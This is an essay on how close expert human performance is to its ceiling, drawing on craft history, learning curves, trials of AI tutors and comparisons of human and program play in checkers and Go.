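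These tests used few instruments, and the owners of the old violins did not let anyone adjust them freely. The results still make it hard to believe that nobody can match the old masters, but they are weaker evidence against a limit on how good a violin can be. Modern makers have electronic measuring equipment and three centuries of additional experience, yet players only moderately preferred their violins to the old ones. We would expect this if both groups were close to the best violin that wood and strings allow. But modern makers might also be copying the old designs too closely because players want an instrument that feels familiar, and comparing existing violins cannot show how good a different design might be.

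### What practice does for one worker

Trial and error can also improve a single person's work. In 1959 the psychologist Edward Crossman proposed that a worker on a repetitive job varies the method more or less at random and keeps whatever proves quicker. As the method improves, fewer of the remaining variations are quicker, so progress slows.

Crossman's best-known evidence came from ten women with different amounts of experience who operated cigar-making machines in a factory. *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman* (Rosenbaum and Janczyk, 2019) corrects the common story that he studied a single cigar roller in Cuba. Women who had made more cigars took less time for each, and the difference was still visible, though tiny, beyond ten million cigars. Since these were different women, part of the difference may come from slower workers leaving the job.

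Crossman described this pattern with what psychologists now call the power law of practice:

T = aP^(−b) + c

Here *T* is the time for one piece of work, *P* is the number already completed, and *c* is the time that practice cannot remove. Suppose that *b* is 0.2, *c* is zero, and a worker takes 10 seconds per cigar after 10,000 cigars. She will take 6.3 seconds after 100,000, 4.0 after a million and 2.5 after ten million. Each tenfold increase in practice cuts the time by 37%, but the last such cut takes nine million cigars. On an ordinary graph the curve looks almost flat by then, although with *c* at zero the formula allows her to keep improving. A flattening curve can therefore mean either that the worker is near a limit or just that further gains require much more practice.

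Rosenbaum and Janczyk conclude that even the most experienced cigar makers had not reached a final level of performance, if there was one. Textbooks often say instead that the workers stopped improving because they had reached the speed of the machine, whose cycle would set a value for *c* that no skill could lower. Evidence from other factories gives better support to the general idea that machines limit improvement. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, reports slower improvement where machines set the pace. By a common rule of thumb in manufacturing, each doubling of total output cuts the labour per unit by about 20% when three-quarters of the work is assembly by hand, and by about 10% when three-quarters is machine work. Greater intelligence would help little in operating a machine that runs at a fixed speed, though it might help an engineer replace the machine.

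The shape of the curve is also less certain than the name "law" suggests. In a chapter of Anderson's *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition* (1981), Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom found the power law in many kinds of tasks and called it ubiquitous. In 2000 Andrew Heathcote and colleagues showed that it fits averages over many people, while an exponential curve usually fits each person better. An exponential curve approaches its final level much sooner, so the choice of curve affects where one would predict a ceiling. Rosenbaum and Janczyk simulated a learner who tries methods at random and keeps the better ones, and both curves explained more than 99% of the variation in the results. With data like that, the curve alone isn't enough to tell how much improvement remains.

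Individual learning curves are often not smooth. Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes work by Donner and Hardy, who examined how people improved at four mental tasks. Some learners improved smoothly, but others progressed in jumps, with up to three breaks between stretches of gradual learning. *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* draws on classic studies of skilled performance to propose that a person improves until progress stalls, gets worse while trying a new method, and then leaps past the old level. Someone who types quickly with two fingers, for example, slows down at first when learning to use all ten. Before the change, the typist's curve would have looked like that of a person at the limit.

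### Whether intelligence matters less with practice

Someone who has made ten million cigars doesn't have to think about each one. If people can perform a well-practiced skill almost without thinking, being cleverer shouldn't help them much, and some evidence supports this.

In 1988 the psychologist Phillip Ackerman published a theory of which abilities matter at each stage of learning. At first, people have to understand the task and remember its rules, so general mental ability predicts who does well. Later, speed at simple mental operations matters more, and finally speed and accuracy of movement. Ackerman limited this sequence to consistent tasks, in which the same situation always calls for the same response. Typing is consistent because the letter *k* is always in the same place. In experiments that included a simplified air-traffic control game, the link between general ability and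 performance weakened with practice on consistent tasks, but much less on tasks that kept presenting something new.

Later research supports the decline better than the explanation for it. In 2001 Charles Keil and Jose Cortina reviewed many studies and found that ability tests generally predict performance less well as time passes. This happened on inconsistent tasks too, which the theory does not predict.

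In other cases, ability still matters after years of practice. Frank Schmidt and colleagues (1988) looked at four army jobs, including cook and vehicle repairer, and found that the gap between workers of higher and lower mental ability stayed about the same over the first five years. Elizabeth Meinz and David Hambrick (2010) tested 57 pianists on playing unfamiliar music at sight. Practice explained almost half of the differences between them, and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, explained another 7%. Working memory helped the most practised pianists as well as the beginners. Neither result contradicts Ackerman's narrower claim, because repairers face new faults and sight-readers face new notes. Crafts contain both kinds of work. Sawing a straight line soon becomes routine, but deciding how to cut a warped board does not.

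The studies also measured people learning a method someone else had chosen. They suggest that a more intelligent person will not make cigars much faster on the same machine after years of practice, but they did not cover people who might design a better machine. As with the figures on top earners, all the participants were human.

Another problem with concluding that intelligence hardly matters in a craft is that it assumes manual skill is something other than intelligence. Pavese, in *Intelligence Socialism*, calls this assumption "elitism", the view that skills such as mathematics and chess have a special connection to intelligence that carpentry and sport lack. Pavese defends the opposing view, "socialism", which holds that no such division exists.

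Pavese shows that elitism, which ranks intellectual work above manual skill, is common in psychology, where the standard intelligence tests have never included manual dexterity or coordination. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle rejected elitism in 1949, arguing that people can do anything intelligently or stupidly, and that a boxer or surgeon shows intelligence in the performance itself, without first having to work out a theory. Robotics gives a further reason to doubt the ranking, because programming a robot to hold an egg without breaking it is harder than programming a computer to play chess.

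Pavese argues that if we judge intelligence by behaviour, all skilled behaviour counts as intelligent, and that similar behaviour probably has similar causes in the mind. The second claim is easier to dispute, because a calculator and a schoolchild can give the same answer by very different means. The philosopher of education Michael Hand instead maintains that "intelligence" ordinarily means a talent for theorising, so applying the word to footballers changes its meaning.

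If Pavese is right, Ackerman's results show only that one form of intelligence gives way to another as people practise. A superintelligence would then have to surpass human manual skill too, and a machine that could design a perfect chair but not carve one would fall short. However, the dispute doesn't affect how much human work can be improved, since a joint with no visible gaps leaves the same room for improvement whether we call the joiner intelligent or merely dexterous.

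### Where copying stops

A maker who copies a design with small changes and keeps only the improvements will stop at a local optimum, such as the gas boiler, no matter how much time they have. To reach a very different and better design, someone would have to accept worse results for a while, and customers rarely pay for those.

Tool steel is a clear example. Smiths harden a cutting tool by heating and cooling it, and by the late nineteenth century they knew that heating it much beyond bright red spoiled it. Around 1899 the engineer Frederick Taylor and the metallurgist Maunsel White, at the Bethlehem Steel company in Pennsylvania, tested higher temperatures. With certain alloys, tools got worse when heated above about 850°C but began to improve again above about 940°C. The best tools were those heated close to their melting point, and they could cut metal at more than twice the previous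 speed. A smith who raised the temperature ten degrees at a time and stopped when the tools got worse would not have found this.

Flat glass shows the same thing for a whole industry. Until the 1950s, manufacturers made the best windows and mirrors from plate glass. They passed molten glass between rollers, which left marks on both faces, and then ground and polished the faces until they were flat and clear. This process wasted about 20% of the glass and required long rows of heavy machinery, with the workers and power to run them. The British company Pilkington had refined the method as far as anyone, and in the 1930s its engineers built a machine that ground both faces of a moving ribbon of glass at once.

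In 1952 Alastair Pilkington, an engineer at the company, began to develop a method that needed no grinding. Molten glass flows onto a bath of molten tin at about 1,000°C and floats. Gravity and surface tension spread it into an even layer, the tin keeps the lower face flat, and the heat smooths the upper one. By the far end of the bath, the glass has cooled to about 600°C and is hard enough to travel over rollers without picking up marks.

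The company announced the float process in 1959, after seven years of work that cost about £7 million. Its first full-scale production line had made unsaleable glass for 14 months. Within about twenty years, float glass had replaced polished plate almost everywhere, and manufacturers now use the process for around 90% of the world's flat glass.

In 1950, polished plate glass was already almost perfectly flat, so an expert could truthfully have said that more intelligence would add little to its flatness. But there was still a lot of room to reduce the cost of a flat window, and better grinding could have achieved only part of that reduction.

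But the idea alone was far from enough. American inventors had patented ways of floating glass on molten metal in 1902 and 1905, and nobody had made them profitable. The scarce inputs were money, a furnace and a company willing to produce 14 months of waste. A superintelligence might have solved the problems with fewer trials, but it would still have needed some way to learn how glass and tin behave at that scale. No one has replaced float glass in more than sixty years, so the industry may now be near a ceiling, though people could have said the same of polished plate before float glass replaced it.

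### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Smith, the economics writer who thinks human judgement may be close to its maximum, also gives a reason to expect large gains in manufacturing. His example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, Smith writes, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. He says that nobody, even at Zeiss, knows the whole method, because each employee uses only some of the necessary tricks, often without being aware of them.

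Philosophers and economists call this tacit knowledge. Smith infers its importance from China's failure so far to copy the mirrors. He argues that if a blueprint were enough, hackers would have stolen it, and if a few employees could explain the method, someone would have paid them to. This is plausible, but Zeiss also has specialised measuring equipment, and a newcomer would need years of investment and a customer willing to wait, so the failure to copy the mirrors doesn't show how much of the difficulty lies in unwritten skill.

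Smith thinks AI could uncover such knowledge. In his example, American refiners of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, would give their workers smart glasses and gloves that record every movement. They would also fit sensors throughout the plant. An AI system would combine the records and suggest small changes. Many would fail, but the refiners would keep those that worked and repeat the process. Smith attributes this kind of gain to handling more data, not to raw intelligence.

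Over 26 years, Frederick Taylor and his colleagues recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 experiments on cutting metal and reduced the results to slide rules that gave the best speed and depth of cut for each job. Taylor reported that in one machine shop, which had made the same product for more than ten years, the new settings and some changes to a machine's pulleys and tools made the machine work between two and a half and nine times as fast. The new tool steel does not explain the gain, because the shop was already using it. Taylor was selling his system, so the figures may be generous. But even the lowest figure would mean experienced machinists had been working at less than half the speed their equipment allowed.

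Taylor counted twelve factors that affect the right cutting speed, such as the hardness of the metal and the shape of the tool, and no one, however careful, can try all their combinations in a working life. Even an old craft may therefore have tested only a small part of what is possible, particularly when many factors interact. Centuries of copying are good evidence that small changes to one feature at a time won't help much, but weaker evidence about changing several features together.

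Recording how people work is more useful in some crafts than in others. A rare-earth refinery produces material all day, and a chemical test soon shows whether a change has helped. A mirror can take months to make, so Zeiss gets few results to learn from, and a camera won't record the slight resistance a polisher feels through the tool. The mirrors are already so smooth that most of the remaining gain probably lies in making them faster and more cheaply. For rare earths, much of the benefit would come from bringing weaker plants up to the level of the best, which would improve typical practice but not best practice. That may still be worth a lot, as it would be among surgeons, whose results for the same operation differ widely.

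Smith's method is the violin makers' method, only much faster. It should reach a local optimum sooner, but small changes to grinding would never have produced float glass. To go further, the system would have to propose changes that make the product worse at first, and the factory would have to let it try them.

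## Teaching

The main reason to think that even a superintelligence would not teach much better than the best human teachers is that pupils have to do the learning themselves. They learn long division by dividing numbers, getting some wrong and finding out why. Their time is also limited. A school that teaches mathematics for four hours a week over 38 weeks provides 152 hours a year, and no pupil pays attention for all of them. Attention and practice time are complementary inputs that a better explanation can't fully replace.

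Teachers have also had a long time to find good methods. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that he learned lists of syllables with fewer repetitions when he spread the work over several days, and schools made pupils recite lessons from memory long before that. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down as much as they could remember. A week later, those who had written it down remembered 56% of the passage, and those who had reread it remembered 42%. If the best teachers already use such methods, a superintelligence may have few simple ones left to discover. Many students still revise by rereading, though, so typical practice has more room to improve than best practice.

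### How fast students learn

If some students learned several times as fast as others from the same practice, we would know that a human brain can learn much faster. *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) looked for such differences and found surprisingly few. The researchers analysed 1.3 million answers from online courses in mathematics, science and languages, from primary school to college. The courses let students practise each skill repeatedly, with help after mistakes. The researchers estimated how accurate each student's first attempts were and how much each further attempt improved the student's accuracy.

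After the lectures and readings, students got about 65% of their first answers right. The lower half averaged about 55% and the upper half about 75%. But most students improved at nearly the same rate, about 2.5 percentage points per attempt.

The researchers measured this improvement in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. The log odds rose by about 0.1 with each attempt. A student who starts at 55% has log odds of 0.20 and needs 1.39 to reach 80%, which takes about twelve attempts. A student who starts at 75% needs only about three. The second student seems to learn much faster, but the difference is mostly that they knew more at the start.

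In *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali found the same pattern in a large sample of students at Carnegie Learning, a company that makes teaching software. In *Critique of Paper*, Skycak objects that the method ignores whatever students learn before the first practice question. If one student understands nearly everything from the lecture and another understands very little, the analysis counts the difference as starting knowledge, even though the first student learned faster. Skycak also thinks the measured rates differ more than the phrase "astonishing regularity" suggests.

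Even if students do learn at similar rates, that doesn't show that teaching can't be much improved. Koedinger and colleagues compared students with one another, not teaching methods. If a better explanation doubled everyone's progress per attempt, students' rates would still be just as similar. The study also measured progress per attempt rather than per hour, so a tutor could help by fitting more useful attempts into a lesson. And students differed widely in what they knew at the start, which suggests that a tutor could help them a lot by finding out what each one has missed.

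### Bloom's two standard deviations

Researchers usually express the effect of teaching in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of one SD moves an average pupil above 84% of the group, and a gain of two SD moves the pupil above 98%.

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that individual tutoring raises scores by two standard deviations. If so, children in ordinary classes were learning much less than they could. Bloom challenged researchers to find a way of teaching whole classes that worked as well as tutoring and cost less. He called this the "two sigma problem", after the Greek letter for a standard deviation.

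The claim came mainly from the doctoral research of two of his students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. For about three weeks, children in the fourth, fifth or eighth grade studied either probability or map-making. Some had ordinary classes of about thirty. Others had mastery learning classes, in which pupils take frequent short tests and keep working on whatever they got wrong. The rest worked with a tutor, alone or with one or two other children. On the final test, the average tutored child scored about two SD above the ordinary-class average, and the average child in the mastery classes scored about one SD above it.

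The tutored children also took the short tests and corrected their mistakes, so perhaps half of the two SD came from mastery learning rather than the tutoring itself. Kurt VanLehn, who studies tutoring software, pointed out in a 2011 review that the tutored children also had to score 90% on the short tests, compared with 80% in the mastery classes.

The final tests covered only the topic taught in those three weeks. Large effects are much easier to produce on such a test than on a standardised test, which covers years of school mathematics. In 1987 the education researcher Robert Slavin reviewed studies of mastery learning in whole classes and found moderate gains on tests that the experimenters had written, but almost none on standardised tests.

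Later reviews found much smaller effects of human tutoring. VanLehn's average was 0.79 SD, mostly from studies that tested the material the tutors had taught. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average in randomised trials of tutoring programmes at about 0.3 SD, which is still among the largest effects of anything schools do. Matthew Kraft and colleagues (2024) reviewed 265 trials and found that large American programmes had only a third to a half of the average effect on standardised tests. Large programmes have to hire more tutors, and supervise them less closely, than a researcher with a few dozen pupils.

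Bloom's result is still some evidence that ordinary teaching leaves room for improvement, at least for a single topic. Children in the ordinary classes evidently missed much of a three-week course that tutored children mastered. But it was a mistake to expect the same gain across everything a child learns at school.

### AI tutors against good human teaching

Trials that compare AI tutors with strong human teaching are the most useful for judging how much room there is to improve on it. In a trial at Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with an active-learning class, where students solve problems together with an instructor's guidance. The 194 students in a physics course took one lesson each way, in random order. Learning gains on a test immediately after the lesson were roughly twice as large with the AI tutor. The typical student finished the AI lesson in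 49 minutes, compared with 60 minutes of class time. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), the researchers had written instructions for each lesson so that the tutor would behave like an experienced teacher.

An active-learning class is a stronger comparison than a lecture, but the students still had to share an instructor. The AI tutor let students work at their own pace and ask as many questions as they liked, so a good human tutor might have produced the same gain.

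*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors directly with human tutors. The researchers gave 2,383 students practice questions for the GRE, an exam for admission to American graduate schools. Each student then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with an expert human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test. Those with AI tutors gained about six percentage points more than those who watched videos. The AI tutors' results were 0.58 points below the human tutors', close enough for the researchers to call the two equivalent overall, though they could not establish this for the verbal questions alone.

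The trial also provides rare evidence on the marginal return to intelligence in teaching, because the AI tutors ran on models of very different ability. Expert tutors clearly preferred some models' lesson plans and practice questions to others', but the researchers detected no difference in how much students learned from the 12 models. Gemma 4 31B, a small model that anyone can download, matched the human tutors and cost about 7 cents a session. GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $21 a session and did not do detectably better.

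This fits the view that a more intelligent tutor adds little, but the test was not very sensitive. Each model taught roughly 165 sessions, so the trial could easily have missed a difference of two or three points between two models, which would be a third or more of the whole benefit of tutoring. Some of the stronger models were also slow, and GPT-5.5 Pro took 31 seconds to answer a message. On the mathematics questions, students with faster tutors sent more messages, those who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and those who solved more gained more. These are only correlations, but they suggest that the amount of practice mattered more than the quality of the plan. No group practised alone, so the trial can't show how much the tutors added to the practice. One hour is also too short to show whether better planning matters over a year.

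### AI tutors in ordinary courses

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Gemini, Google's AI model, in about half their lessons for eight weeks, with two pupils sharing each device. Their teachers chose the goals, wrote the first questions and led a discussion afterwards. The other classes had their usual lessons. Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49).

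The researchers equate this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. That figure is large mainly because pupils in poor countries typically progress slowly; the conversion implies an average gain of only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year. Pupils who were already good at mathematics benefited more. The country studied also has too few qualified teachers, so the gain is weak evidence of how an AI would compare with an excellent teacher.

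In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors decided how to use AI in their own courses. Their designs included practice exams, tutors that asked questions instead of giving answers, and simulated clients for students to interview. The trial included about 7,200 students over three semesters. Scores on exams taken without AI were 0.32 SD higher than in courses that had not yet introduced AI, with a wide confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.59. The trial could not show which designs worked best.

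Oreopoulos and Low tested an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. Pupils who were behind in mathematics practised with Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, and could ask its AI tutor, Khanmigo, for hints. The comparison classes had their usual extra lessons, often with other practice software. The programme raised scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for a pupil who took part for a full year, which is about what they would expect from Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

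Nearly all the pupils tried the tutor, but the typical pupil asked it for help in only 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the others were bare answers, clicks on suggested questions, or messages such as "idk" (I don't know). The trial therefore measured the effect of offering pupils a tutor more than the effect of tutoring.

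Low use was an even greater problem in a trial at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors, teaching 2,379 students in total, would add an AI study assistant to their course websites (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 SD, with weaker statistical support.

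*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that only about 15% of the students who had the assistant used it. If the harm had fallen only on them, each would have lost about 2.5 SD (0.37/0.15), enough to drop from the middle of the class almost to the bottom. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) considers such a large effect implausible with so little use. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer. The rest had it on the default setting, which gives the answer. The trial is a reason to be careful about adding such assistants to courses, but it is weak evidence about tutoring.

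AI help can reduce learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school pupils unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These pupils solved more practice problems than pupils without access, but did worse when both groups later took an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided this harm. A more intelligent system could solve even harder homework, so it may also reduce learning unless it withholds answers that pupils need to work out themselves.

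A successful trial shows that the teaching it used as a comparison could be improved by at least the size of the gain. In those Sierra Leonean schools, for example, better teaching than the ordinary mathematics lessons could probably raise scores by at least a few hundredths of an SD, and more likely by about a quarter of an SD. A disappointing result doesn't limit how much teaching could improve, because a better tutor, or the same tutor in a better lesson, might have done more, and none of these trials used a superintelligence. The trials at Harvard and with GRE students had strong human comparisons but lasted only a lesson or an hour, while the longer trials mostly compared AI with typical teaching.

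### Strong teachers and scripted lessons

Differences between human teachers also indicate how much teaching matters. Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff (2014) used the school records of about 2.5 million American children to estimate how much each teacher raised test scores, after adjusting for pupils' earlier results. A teacher one SD better than average (better than about 84% of teachers) raised scores in a year by about 0.14 SD in mathematics and about 0.10 SD in English.

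A teacher two SD above average, roughly the best in fifty, would therefore raise mathematics scores by about 0.28 SD. The average tutoring programme has about the same effect. The comparison is rough, because the tests, pupils and lengths of time differ, but it shows that 0.3 SD is a large effect for teaching.

These figures support the view that teaching has low headroom. Teachers vary widely in knowledge, experience and intelligence, but replacing an average teacher with one of the best moves a typical pupil only from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. However, nearly all teachers teach 20 to 30 children at once, from a similar curriculum and for similar hours. Like the cigar makers, who differed in skill but used the same machines, they differ in skill but work under the same arrangement. We therefore can't tell from the differences between them what a different arrangement might achieve.

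A very different approach is to write lessons centrally and have teachers follow a script. *Can Education Be Standardized?* (Gray-Lobe et al., 2022) studied a chain of more than 400 private schools in Kenya where teachers read detailed lessons from tablet computers. These teachers had less formal education, less experience and lower pay than public school teachers. The researchers used a scholarship lottery to compare children who got a place with similar children who did not. After two years in these schools, primary pupils were ahead by the equivalent of 0.89 years of schooling, and younger children by 1.48 years.

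The gain can't be attributed to the scripts alone, because the schools also had longer hours and checked on their teachers every day. Still, it is far larger than most education programmes achieve, and it did not require unusually skilled teachers in the classroom. It shows that a carefully organised programme can do much better than typical practice, but not that anyone could improve on the best teachers, who might do worse with a script.

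AI can narrow the same gap. In an experiment that Oreopoulos and Low describe, human tutors received suggestions from an AI while they taught. Their pupils were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the least experienced tutors' pupils gained most. We would expect this pattern if the AI was mainly passing on what good tutors already do.

### What a much better tutor could change

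People who expect a superintelligence to teach far better usually think that, besides explaining things more clearly, it could choose what each pupil should study next, work out why a pupil keeps making the same mistake, and make more pupils want to learn. The best tested of these is choosing what a pupil should study next.

Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian (2019) tested software that chose exercises to suit what each child already knew. They held a lottery for access among 619 pupils in Delhi, many of them several years behind the school curriculum. After four and a half months, the winners scored 0.37 standard deviations (SD) higher in mathematics and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi. They also had small-group lessons with an assistant, so the choice of exercises may not explain the whole gain. In the richer countries where most trials take place, practice software usually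 adds between 0.05 and 0.20 SD. Matching the work to the pupil helps most where schools do it badly, and fairly simple software can already do much of this matching. A superintelligence would have to find a considerably better order of topics to produce a second gain of the same size.

The evidence on diagnosing pupils' misunderstandings is more ambiguous. VanLehn compared human tutors with software that gave feedback at different levels of detail. Programs that only marked the final answer raised scores by 0.31 SD, while programs that responded to each step of the solution raised them by 0.76 SD, almost as much as human tutors. Programs that discussed the reasoning within a step did no better than that. VanLehn called this the "interaction plateau". It may reflect diminishing returns to closer attention. But VanLehn also noted that human tutors rarely work out in detail what a pupil has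 misunderstood, so the plateau may mean only that more conversation doesn't help when nobody uses it to find the mistake.

In the GRE trial, the AI tutors received every answer a student had given on the first test, and experts rated some of their plans much higher than others. The higher-rated plans did not lead to detectably more learning in an hour. Researchers could test diagnosis properly by giving pupils who keep making the same error either an explanation aimed at its cause or an equally clear general one, then testing them a few months later. If accurate diagnosis made little difference, that would be good evidence that a more perceptive tutor would add little.

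Motivation could matter more than either of these, and researchers know least about how far a tutor can change it. Partway through the second year in Tennessee, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but pupils did not use it noticeably more. In another American programme that Oreopoulos and Low cite, human tutors encouraged children to use reading software, and the children used it more but did not read better. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which students found classes less interesting and felt less motivated when their teachers used AI.

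Other results are more encouraging. In Sierra Leone, where teachers built the AI into their lessons, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes completed at least the 12 hours the researchers had asked for. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that half of 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona solved at least two problems a week with an AI tutor that could speak as a cartoon of their own teacher. These pupils scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used the tutor less, but they may have been keener on mathematics to begin with.

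Oreopoulos and Low estimate that each hour of practice in their trial raised scores by about 0.007 SD. If that rate held, an extra hour on each of 180 school days would add about 1.3 SD (180 × 0.0072), several times the effect of an ordinary tutoring programme. The true gain would almost certainly be smaller, because the estimate comes from pupils who practised for about half an hour a week, and tired children learn less. But a tutor that made children want to practise that much could still go far beyond present results, even if it explained things no better than a good teacher does. No trial has shown that a tutor can motivate most children to this degree, and some children would have good reasons to spend the hour on something else.

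## Board games as a measure of human distance from perfect play

We know exactly what the best possible player can achieve in checkers, whereas nobody knows how much children could learn from the best possible teacher. In Go and chess, we can compare people with programs that are much closer to perfect play. Players have studied all three games for centuries, so we can use them to see how close long practice brings people to perfect play and how well experts judge the remaining distance.

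Chess players measure strength with a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. With an 800-point lead, the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. For a player who starts level with the opponent, the first 400 points therefore add 0.41 to the expected score, and the next 400 add only 0.08. Returns seem to fall steeply when measured by score, which cannot exceed 1, but not when measured by rating, which has no upper limit.

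Ratings compare players only with one another. If everybody made the same mistakes, their ratings would not reflect them. To measure how far players are from perfect play, we need either a solution to the game or an opponent much closer to perfect.

### Checkers

The American mathematician Marion Tinsley dominated checkers for more than forty years. According to ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers*, he won all nine of his world championship matches and lost only seven of the many tens of thousands of games he played between 1950 and 1995. Other counts of his losses differ slightly.

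Two of those losses were to Chinook, a program written by Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta. Tinsley won their 1992 match in London, with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. The first six games of the 1994 rematch were draws. Tinsley then had to withdraw because he was ill, and he died the following year.

In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play leads to a draw. Their computers worked backwards from finished games to find the correct result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion positions. The computers also searched forwards from the opening position until they reached positions whose results they already had. Checkers has about 500 billion billion positions, but the search needed only a tiny fraction of them, because proving that a side can avoid losing requires only one good answer to each of the opponent's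 moves. Even so, dozens of computers worked on the problem over 18 years, according to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*.

Nobody can do better than draw against a perfect checkers player. Tinsley lost only two of his 45 match games against Chinook. If a perfect player had beaten him as often as Chinook did in 1992, and the other games had been draws, he would have scored 47%, compared with a maximum of 50%. A perfect player might have beaten him more often, since Chinook still made mistakes in 1992. But his record is about the best evidence there is of a person performing close to a known limit.

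His results were closer to perfect than anyone's understanding of the game. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* shows a position that masters had considered a win for White for 97 years, until Chinook proved them wrong in less than a second. Masters could be wrong about such positions and still draw, because a small mistake in checkers often doesn't change the result.

Perfect play is also not always the best way to beat a person. A checkers program that picked at random among moves that keep the draw would never lose, but it might beat club players less often than Tinsley did, because he knew which positions people find difficult.

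### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board wins. The game has far too many positions for a proof like the one for checkers. But it has a convenient way to measure the gap between two players, because the weaker one can start with extra stones on the board.

Go professionals used to guess how many handicap stones they would need against God. BobMyers (2005), in *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength*, cites a book by the Go programmer Bruce Wilcox for the answer that most estimates put perfect play three ranks, or roughly three stones, above the top professionals. One professional reportedly would not have bet his life on a game with fewer than four stones.

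The American Go Association's ratings, as BobMyers understands them, assume that a player one stone stronger wins 83% of even games and a player two stones stronger wins 97%. A professional three stones from perfection would therefore lose nearly every even game against a perfect player.

Professionals did not expect a machine to get that far so soon. Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, predicted that he would win his March 2016 match against Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1. A year later AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0.

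Since then, people have mostly played the best programs with a handicap. The American Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed by Lantz in *Go Lives*, estimates that the Chinese program FineArt wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals who start with two stones. That handicap is worth about 18 points. Each further stone adds 12.5 to 16.5 points, according to estimates from the open-source program KataGo in Nordic Go Dojo's *Table*.

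A contributor to the online discussion *Have the new AI-inspired patterns influenced the way handicap games are played?* describes a series in which the professional Kim Yoonyoung lost every game to the Go program KataGo, mostly while receiving three handicap stones. Another professional, Choi Cheolhan, beat it with two stones. When organisers announced a handicap event for professionals in April 2026, xela, in *Code Name*, expected the professionals to need three or four stones.

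In 2019 Sorin started a discussion, *3 stones handicap against AI*, of the Korean professional Shin Jinseo's claim that no program could ever give the top players a four-stone handicap. In July 2026 Shin, by then the world's best player by a wide margin, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favor. He lost the first and won the others by 4.5 and 11.5 points. Headlines such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* left out the handicap.

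信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin began the final game against KataGo 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. Such estimates assume that both sides play as well as the program from then on. Professionals with about the same lead lose nine games in ten to the Go program FineArt.

The conditions helped Shin. He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Morse thinks the organisers had also turned down the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively in handicap games. The match was also very short. A player with a 15% chance of winning each game would win a three-game match about 6% of the time.

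Still, Shin lost only 7 of his 18.5 points in the last game, and moving first in Go is worth about 7 points. Morse doesn't believe this means Shin could almost have kept the game even with no advantage except the first move, and there is good reason to agree. Shin was far enough ahead to give up points on purpose to keep the game simple, and he could not have done that in an even game.

Nobody knows how far KataGo itself is from perfect play, but Morse is confident that the distance is less than one stone, which is worth about 14 points. When KataGo plays against itself, its mistakes typically lose only fractions of a point, and neither side can win by much.

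But two copies of a program misjudge the same positions. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program to look for positions that KataGo misjudged. The new program beat KataGo in more than 97% of their games, though ordinary amateurs could beat it easily. It won by surrounding a ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe. KataGo's developers have since trained it on such positions, but in 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues still found ways to beat versions trained this way. A perfect player who knew about these weaknesses could win by much more than 14 points.

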